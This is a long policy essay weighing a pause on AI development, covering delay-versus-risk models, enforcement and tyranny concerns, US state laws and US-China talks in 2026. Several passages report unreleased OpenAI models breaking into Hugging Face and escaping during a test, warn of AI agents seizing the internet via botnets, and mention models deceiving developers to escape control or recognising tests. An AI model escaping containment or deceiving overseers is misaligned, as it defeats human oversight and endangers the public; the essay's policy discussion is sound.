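However, the model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everybody has the same constant chance of dying and an average of 40 years left, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real rate is 0.75 per cent. The difference matters a lot when the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, so that the first year of waiting cuts the risk by about two points. In Bostrom's model, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more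 than about two points (2.5 multiplied by the 80 per cent chance that AI would have gone well), so a long wait isn't justified. With the real death rate, the threshold is only 0.6 points, and the best delay lengthens from eight months to about 11 years. It would still be more than eight years if the death rate rose to 1 per cent as people now alive grew older. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, though, the best choice would still be not to wait.

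Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, with a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it widely. On this view, a treaty that stopped training now would impose the pause too early.

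But this plan depends on containing a dangerous system while researchers study it. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and it escaped during a test. If the danger starts before release, some of the waiting has to happen before anyone builds the system.

Bostrom doesn't present his results as a policy recommendation, and he leaves out future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers this omission reckless. He points out that many people care about those who will live after them, and doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but he offers no survey of what people would accept. A pause also raises a problem of consent, because people who might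 have lived longer with AI would die during it without having been asked.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who would have been born later from living. Suppose that another 100 billion people would otherwise live, and that each of them counts as much as a person alive today. The 60 million deaths from a year's delay are then about 0.06 per cent of the lives that extinction would end or prevent, so the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points, rather than 0.75. A longer future would lower that figure further. In an earlier paper, Bostrom calculated that a delay of over 10 million years could be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

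A long delay could harm future generations in a different way, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation during the wait, and safe superintelligence might have prevented it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other existential dangers combined, and to raise it if not. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the same two risks and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be rational for humanity. If the other dangers amounted to 0.1 per cent a year, each year of waiting would have to cut the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still far below 0.75.

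Barnett distrusted such arguments. They only work if people today are replaceable and the society that ends a very long pause is as good as ours. He found it odd to worry that AI might have the wrong values but not that human values might get worse over thousands of years. This is a good objection to a million-year pause, but it has little force against one that lasts five years.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones also weighs AI's benefits against the risk of extinction, but he starts with gains in wealth. In his first example, which uses invented figures, AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction.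 If the value of extra money falls faster than that, which Jones thinks is a more sensible assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

How much people would lose from a pause depends much more on whether AI would cure diseases than on how rich it would make them. In another version, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. With the value of extra money falling at the same faster rate, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent if AI only speeds up growth, and up to 7.1 per cent if it makes everyone infinitely rich. If faster growth comes with half the death rate, they should accept up to 29 per cent.

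Jones also finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But he compares having AI with never having it. A five-year pause would not deprive people born 200 years from now of longer lives, so the result gives little reason to refuse one. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses to the model, and after a correction to his code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

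### Would enforcement create a tyranny?

Barnett thought a long pause would need something close to a world government. Countries have failed to get rid of tax havens, because any country that offers low taxes attracts other people's money. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more, so he expected some country to break it unless a very strong authority prevented it. That authority might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

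An effective agreement would also have to monitor more people as AI became cheaper to train. Even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, continued progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and shared ideas, so preventing new ones would mean policing what people write. Barnett tentatively concluded that governments could probably sustain a pause for more than a few decades only by building a global police state.

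As an illustration, Barnett borrowed the "freedom tag" from an earlier essay by Bostrom. It is a collar with cameras and microphones that everybody wears, while officers in monitoring stations watch for suspicious behaviour. Barnett also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, since East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how long it lasts. The inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty would monitor data centres and AI researchers, not ordinary households. At the chip speeds assumed in the draft, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,600 H100 chips about two years. But if training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after about seven years a single H100 could train an equally good model in the same two years. A two-year pause could therefore be enforced by inspecting large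 data centres, but a 20-year pause would require either an effective ban on research or a way to monitor everyone who owned a powerful chip.

One commenter told Barnett that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. That seems right for democracies, where voters who support inspections of data centres may not put up with inspections of their homes. But if people would abandon a pause to avoid totalitarianism, the pause is less likely to last, so advocates can't rely on this argument and also promise a pause of several decades.

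An agreement could lock in today's ranking of countries and companies, a danger less frightening than a police state but more likely. MIRI's draft would favour the countries already ahead, because it gives the United States and China vetoes and limits chip sales to outsiders. Companies that already had the best models could keep selling them without fear that a newcomer would train a better one.

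The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar imbalance. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from building nuclear weapons. India refused to join, partly for that reason.

This inequality would also affect who loses most from a delay. Jones finds that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to accept more risk. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do. An agreement run by two powerful governments would give many of these people no say in how long they wait.

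### What could a better agreement fix?

Advocates can answer some of these objections by changing the agreement. Bostrom, who lists many ways a pause could backfire, describes a limited version that might avoid several of them. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous AI, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

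A fixed period makes it harder for a pause to become permanent, particularly if the limits lapse unless both governments vote to renew them. The pause could still become permanent, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally due to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, though they did so openly and most of them considered the treaty a success. A known end date also makes the hardware overhang worse.

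An agreement that covers only the largest training runs does less harm, because inspectors have no reason to watch ordinary people and companies can keep developing specialised medical AI. But this narrow limit weakens as training methods improve, so it suits a short pause better than a long one.

Inspectors from several countries would make it harder for one government to use the agreement to spy or to punish a competitor. If only the United States and China choose the inspectors, though, the two could still protect each other at everyone else's expense. Giving other countries a say would reduce that danger but slow decisions.

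Designing an agreement well doesn't settle whether the world would be freer without one. A company or government that controlled far stronger AI than anyone else might gain more power than any inspectorate would have. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who obey them, and AI could replace many of those people. Bostrom warns that a national pause that exempted the military could move AI development out of public view and raise the risk of a coup. An international ban that also covered military projects might avoid that. But he thinks such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

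How much this matters depends on how likely unrestrained AI is to concentrate power or cause a catastrophe. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of showing that one was imminent, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and follow ordinary human morality. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that reassurance but doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

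Suppose that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and that an agreement would halve the risk of extinction from AI. If that risk is 10 per cent, the agreement is worthwhile as long as it adds less than five percentage points, net, to the chance of tyranny. If the risk is 1 per cent, adding more than half a point makes the agreement a mistake. For someone whose estimate of extinction risk is as low as Belrose's, even a small chance that a worldwide pause would lead to tyranny is a strong reason to oppose it.

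## Do campaigns and modest national laws bring an agreement closer?

Advocates can try to make their own government want an agreement with China, either by organising voters or by winning smaller laws that a treaty could build on later. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all of them vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats a 56–44 Senate majority, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republicans. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them. If AI safety became a cause for Democrats alone, advocates might win more state laws and still have little chance of a lasting treaty.

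### The case against a popular movement

Some people who want rules on AI think that organising the public would do more harm than good. Leicht argued this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when the campaign group PauseAI was growing and two well-known advocates were about to publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Leicht argues that a movement needs a simple demand that stays useful for years, as the Brexit campaign had. AI safety has no such demand because the best policies change with the technology. In his view, a movement built around a training limit of about 10²⁵ operations would have been fighting for something unworkable by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

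He also expected other causes to take over any movement large enough to matter, because it would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that did nothing to prevent catastrophe.

A movement might even undermine support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht largely credits public opposition, voiced by the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If AI safety donors had organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought. A movement would also hurt experts, because people would associate them with the most extreme protesters. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates,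 but only when the public sees the two as separate, which would be difficult if the same donors paid for both.

Leicht prefers small groups with narrow aims. One of his examples is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

The vote on the ban only partly supports his argument, though. It shows that public pressure can beat the industry in Congress, but the people who applied it had their own reasons. Someone who wants to stop Washington overriding the states may have no interest in a treaty with China.

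### What happened when the public got involved

In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued the opposite. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups would shape the result. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* had reported that victories won only through experts were fragile. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Advocates working inside regulatory bodies helped get testing and transparency rules into the EU's AI Act, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

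Other advocates add that keeping quiet would not have avoided a fight. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so they would have noticed any serious bill. These advocates also argue that people learn to lobby by lobbying, and that the field has too few people talking to politicians relative to its number of researchers. These are good answers to anyone who wants to wait for a better moment, but they are weaker against Leicht, who approves of expert lobbying and objects to the mass movement. A movement may also take too long. British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and needed 20 years to get a law against the slave trade.

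Few people protest out of fear of extinction alone. A March 2026 protest against the AI race in San Francisco drew a couple of hundred people at most. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and found that, of the harms it tested, environmental damage did the most to make people willing to act and extinction did the least.

Support for rules of some kind is much broader. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. In an NBC exit poll the following November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But someone who accepts slower progress may still object if China takes the lead. Politicians could also satisfy most of these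 voters without doing anything about the risk of extinction.

Leicht was therefore right that other issues would dominate. On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and much of the anger behind those votes came from people worried about water, electricity bills and jobs. But safety advocates did not create that anger, and it would have grown without them. If they stay away from meetings about data centres, nobody there will ask for an international agreement.

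Joining in is risky, however, because a city that blocks a data centre over electricity bills will do so whatever China does. If enough places did the same, the United States could slow down alone and get nothing from China in return.

Leicht's fear about extremists has also come partly true. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, which is plausible but hard to prove. The attack did no obvious damage to support for AI regulation in Illinois, where the state's House unanimously passed a law on frontier AI in May, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

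### Did advocates cause the backlash?

The AI industry would probably have spent heavily on elections even without a campaign about extinction. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the industry's method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward politicians it liked and punish those it didn't. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and some of OpenAI's investors, copied that method in August 2025. Public First, the rival network that supports stricter rules, appeared months later, so its money did not prompt the industry's effort.

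Leading the Future clearly targeted Alex Bores because he wrote New York's AI safety law, spending about $8 million to defeat him when he ran for Congress in June 2026. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, and other state legislators will have noticed.

But the attack on Bores also did the industry some harm. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that the company's president withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress.

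The groups' overall results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Her count mixes the two industries, though, and Democrats did well almost everywhere that year.

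Without advocates, there would have been no SB 1047 for California's governor to veto in 2024. Critics of the campaign worried that politicians elsewhere would take the defeat as proof that the case for such laws was weak. It had no such effect in California, where Governor Newsom signed SB 53, by the same author, a year later. Two other large states followed. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. From this single case, nobody can tell whether the veto deprived advocates of a stronger law or whether the stronger bill made the milder one look reasonable.

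Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mixed causes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. That Act was about AI decisions on jobs, housing and credit, and had little to do with catastrophic risks.

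Companies also had a reason to want one national rule, whatever safety advocates did. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law. Some advocates think their colleagues made Republicans hostile by working so closely with the Biden administration. Others reply that Republicans disliked regulation anyway and would have rejected most things Biden supported.

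A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026 as a direct response to safety laws. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the safety laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that a June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

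After the election the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Her version might protect more people, but the bill could lose its bipartisan support. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

AI shows other signs of becoming a party issue. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won by campaigning against technology companies, while some of the industry's biggest donors gave mainly to Republicans. Those campaigns focused much more on data centres and billionaires than on extinction. The parties still cooperate on safety itself. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve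 State Authority in National AI Framework*, the country's governors agreed across party lines in November that Washington should handle national and international risks while states keep control of areas they already oversee.

### What can a modest law achieve?

An advocate who wants a worldwide ban might support a disclosure law because it could make stronger measures easier to pass or enforce, even though the law itself won't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Tests, incident reports and whistleblowers may reveal something alarming enough to make governments act. Officials also learn which companies can train the most powerful models, and politicians get used to the idea of regulating them.

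Modest national laws have drawbacks. Advocates could have spent the same time on a stronger law, although they lose little by supporting a modest bill if no stronger one is competing with it. Politicians may decide that they have dealt with the problem. Even light rules can slow useful progress a little.

Some modest measures would help a later agreement more than others.

| Measure | How it could help a later agreement | Main weakness |
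|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Fewer rivals reach the frontier, and governments learn to track chips. | China may build its own chips sooner or become less willing to cooperate. |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal what inspectors miss. | Someone has to notice a problem and speak up. |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Governments get evidence of danger. | Models may recognise that they are being tested. |
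| Published safety plans | Outsiders can compare a company's promises with its behaviour. | Most leading companies already publish plans. |
| Incident reports | Officials hear about near misses. | A serious incident may go unnoticed or come too late. |
| Notice of large training runs | Governments know who is training what. | Knowing achieves little unless there is a limit to enforce. |
| Security rules against theft | A leader can slow down without rivals stealing its models. | Stopping a capable government would take much stricter rules. |

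Export controls and whistleblower protection look best when each policy is judged on its own, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities. Chipmakers are the only powerful group with much reason to oppose export controls, and protecting whistleblowers burdens honest companies very little. The order changes if the aim is a treaty. Advance notice of training runs does almost nothing alone, but a limit on training would be impossible to enforce without it. Export controls become more doubtful, because the country they are meant to hold back would also have to sign the treaty.

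### Do modest laws spread and get stronger?

Supporters of modest laws often see them as stepping stones, because each law creates expertise and a precedent that allow the next to require more. Others argue that a weak law is a substitute for a strong one, because it relieves the pressure on politicians and makes people feel safer than they are. Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals, asking whether agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues combined the experiments in 1983 and found mixed results, and the AI laws themselves are better evidence.

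| Law | Models it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, including attempts to make a model misbehave, and disclosure |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | The same | Similar duties, plus one outside audit when a developer becomes large enough |
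| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | The same | Similar duties, plus an outside audit every year |

In the American states, each of these laws has drawn on earlier ones, and the audit rules have become stricter. California's law was a model for Illinois's, according to Mondaq. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, and is now in three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. So useful parts of a rule can survive even after a hostile government abolishes it. Fiefia also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees, which would bring the approach to a Republican state.

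The three states have about 20 per cent of the American population, but their lawmakers estimate that they make up 40 per cent of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Their laws apply to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever the company is based. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and published a safety framework designed to fit all three laws.

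Laws can also get weaker. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder version in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The EU has delayed some of the main provisions of its own AI Act. Colorado's original law covered every business that used AI for certain decisions, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of very large companies, so fewer people have a reason to fight them.

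The Illinois law is stronger than the label "disclosure law" suggests. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must explain how they deal with the risks of models they use only inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, they must also report when a model deceives them to escape their control, if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether that would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. Most of these duties, including the audits, do not start until January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, so anyone who expects dangerous AI before then can't rely on them.

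There are few estimates of what regulation would cost. Scott Alexander's figure of 1 to 2 per cent of training costs is still a guess. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that its own stricter proposals would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, which it put at less than 1 per cent of 2025 revenue. Both estimates come from people who favour regulation.

CCIA, an industry group on the other side, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government a much larger sum, about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in working out what an audit costs OpenAI or Anthropic. TechNet, another industry group, objects more specifically that the Illinois audits would require private auditors to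 make very subjective judgements.

### Would a treaty follow?

Demands for more regulation grew after California passed SB 53. Illinois passed a law that adds yearly audits, and Trahan now wants federal audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. This is only weak evidence against the view that modest laws relieve political pressure, because anger about data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks kept the subject in the news. In a quieter year, people might think the laws are enough. Companies may also welcome mild laws for that reason. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in the same year that its president's money helped to defeat Bores.

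The history of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, offers some support for both views. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. Other uses then grew, and plans for further American limits stalled for years. But American chemical companies eventually supported international limits, partly because they did not want strict rules that foreign competitors escaped, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. AI companies could come to want a treaty for the same reason. However, no country expected CFCs to give it military dominance, so governments had much less to gain by refusing to sign than they might with AI.

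So far, the clearest copying has been among American states, which can't make treaties. California's privacy law is a discouraging precedent, because about 20 other states copied it while Congress went years without passing a comparable law. EU and state laws also cover different models, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

The state laws also create only part of what a treaty would need. They produce auditors, safety plans and incident reports, but no chip counts or data centre inspections. Export controls come closer to providing those. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. An agreement to limit training would depend on similar checks. Auditors in Illinois would be more useful for a less ambitious agreement, in which countries accepted the same safety tests for their largest models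 and let outsiders check the results.

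## What have governments agreed so far, and what part did advocacy play?

Between 2023 and 2025, governments held several large meetings on advanced AI, but none set a limit on how fast anyone may develop it.

| Meeting | What the participants agreed | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. | More meetings |
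| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, among them China's Zhipu AI, promised to define unacceptable risks and hold back models that exceeded them. | Published safety plans, which no government could enforce |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, called for inclusive and sustainable AI. | Nothing specific |
| G7 summit in Canada, June 2025 | The leaders promised to help businesses and governments use more AI. | No limits on developers |

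Advocates helped bring about the Bletchley meeting. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined researchers in signing a one-sentence warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the three company heads that month and announced the summit in June. The governments that attended commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. The early campaign therefore won official attention and some publicly funded expertise, but no commitment that would be hard for a government to keep. A smaller group at Bletchley, which did not include China, backed a more specific but also voluntary plan for governments to help test new models before release.

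By 2025 even the wording of the agreements had softened. Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little about national security. The American complaint was nearly the opposite. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He was clearly talking about people who fear the technology, so part of the retreat may have been a reaction against them. But the Trump administration wanted fewer rules for technology companies in general, and France used the summit to attract investment, so the tone would probably have changed anyway. The retreat removed no limits, because none existed. The main loss was a regular occasion for American and Chinese officials to discuss catastrophic risks together.

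### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, counted more than 1,300 signatures from every frontier AI company in the country. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down later, and OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse the letter without changing what they were doing.

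Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer of 2026, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

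His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and that Anthropic could remove sensitive details from their findings but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The article also notes that this lets others watch Anthropic's work without slowing it.

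In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from the US government, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back. In the third step, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei sorted possible agreements with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and according to Infobae he said it was right at the edge of what is possible.

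He also wanted the United States to stay ahead in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his demands for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. China would therefore have been invited to cooperate in the same document that called for sanctions against it.

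### Did the essay harden Washington's position?

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days. President Trump rejected it within three days, calling the fear of AI a "hoax". WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he described the calls for government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

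This was harsh but hardly a change of policy, and nobody needed to provoke President Trump into opposing a slowdown. By mid-2025 he had already revoked President Biden's order on AI, and his administration had published its plan for winning the AI race.

His refusal still mattered because the plan depended on him. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht said that companies would next have to agree on a suitable pace, and then on how to check it. Government would have to remove the legal barriers to their cooperation, write the result into law so that no company could defect, and eventually extend it to other countries. He added that some of the industry had not joined the consensus, and that one major developer carrying on alone could leave almost as much risk as before.

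At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei later wrote that the steps in it were similar to his embedded evaluators. The timing suggests that the companies' campaign, together with the security incidents, had some effect on the White House. But the accord lets the companies decide the pace of development, and because it is voluntary, they can withdraw.

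### Did it harden Beijing's?

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about Amodei's essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as WYSO reported.

In a longer article four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Chinese analysts argue that the American executives want to turn a short technical lead into permanent rules that keep others out. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, also suspects that Anthropic was preparing an excuse for investors in case its growth slowed. The newspaper notes that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and that the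 company had agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years. OpenAI, which endorsed the slowdown, had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

These are good reasons to doubt that the companies had already slowed down, but they don't show that the danger is invented. Global Times accepts that some safety concerns are legitimate and need international discussion. Its suspicion isn't only Chinese, either. It quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who called the proposal regulatory capture.

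Global Times says that Guo was answering a question about the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. So Guo's reply is better evidence that Beijing resented being treated as the threat than that it had considered a mutual slowdown and refused. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, makes a related complaint about the effect on Western countries. Its writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study which found that describing adversaries in negative terms makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against a common threat. As the writer admits, the study was about the public, not the officials who negotiate with China.

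The quarrel had also begun before the essay came out. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted a monopoly on AI. Export controls on chips are older still. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told WYSO that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wants it while limiting Chinese access to computing power.

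Politer wording would probably have changed the tone of the answer but not its substance. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but believe a runaway acceleration is still a long way off because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. Policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Most new public models in China must pass a series of tests, which generally target political and social dangers like these. Officials who expect no crisis soon have little reason to slow down, and Chinese companies are trying to go faster to catch up.

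A New Indian Express column summarises a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models two players, one ahead of the other. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to speed up. That outcome disappears when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. Cutting off the follower's chips does not have the same effect. The columnist complains that Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

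The complaint is fair if the aim is to get China to agree. Chip controls limit the damage if China never agrees, and a government unsure of China's intentions might want both the controls and an agreement. Evidence of danger would have to convince Beijing, though, and Beijing could easily dismiss American warnings as salesmanship. Scott Singer, the other contributor to the Carnegie discussion, thinks China's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

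### What produced the September dialogue?

Eleven days after Guo's remark, the two governments were cooperating on AI to a limited extent. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The US government called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in November.

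The two governments would probably have agreed to a dialogue of this kind without any advocacy campaign. Trump had said in November 2025 that Xi would visit the United States during 2026, and American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Leaders who meet on a state visit need something to announce, and a new dialogue is one of the easiest things to agree on.

But the agenda for the meeting changed over the summer. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concerns about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top. Both the incidents and the people who publicised them created those concerns, and it is hard to separate the two. OpenAI's models would have broken into Hugging Face with or without advocacy. However, much of what the public knows about the attack comes from METR, which exists because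 people worried about such risks years earlier. Governments might have treated the attack as one company's mistake, but Amodei presented it as a warning to the whole industry.

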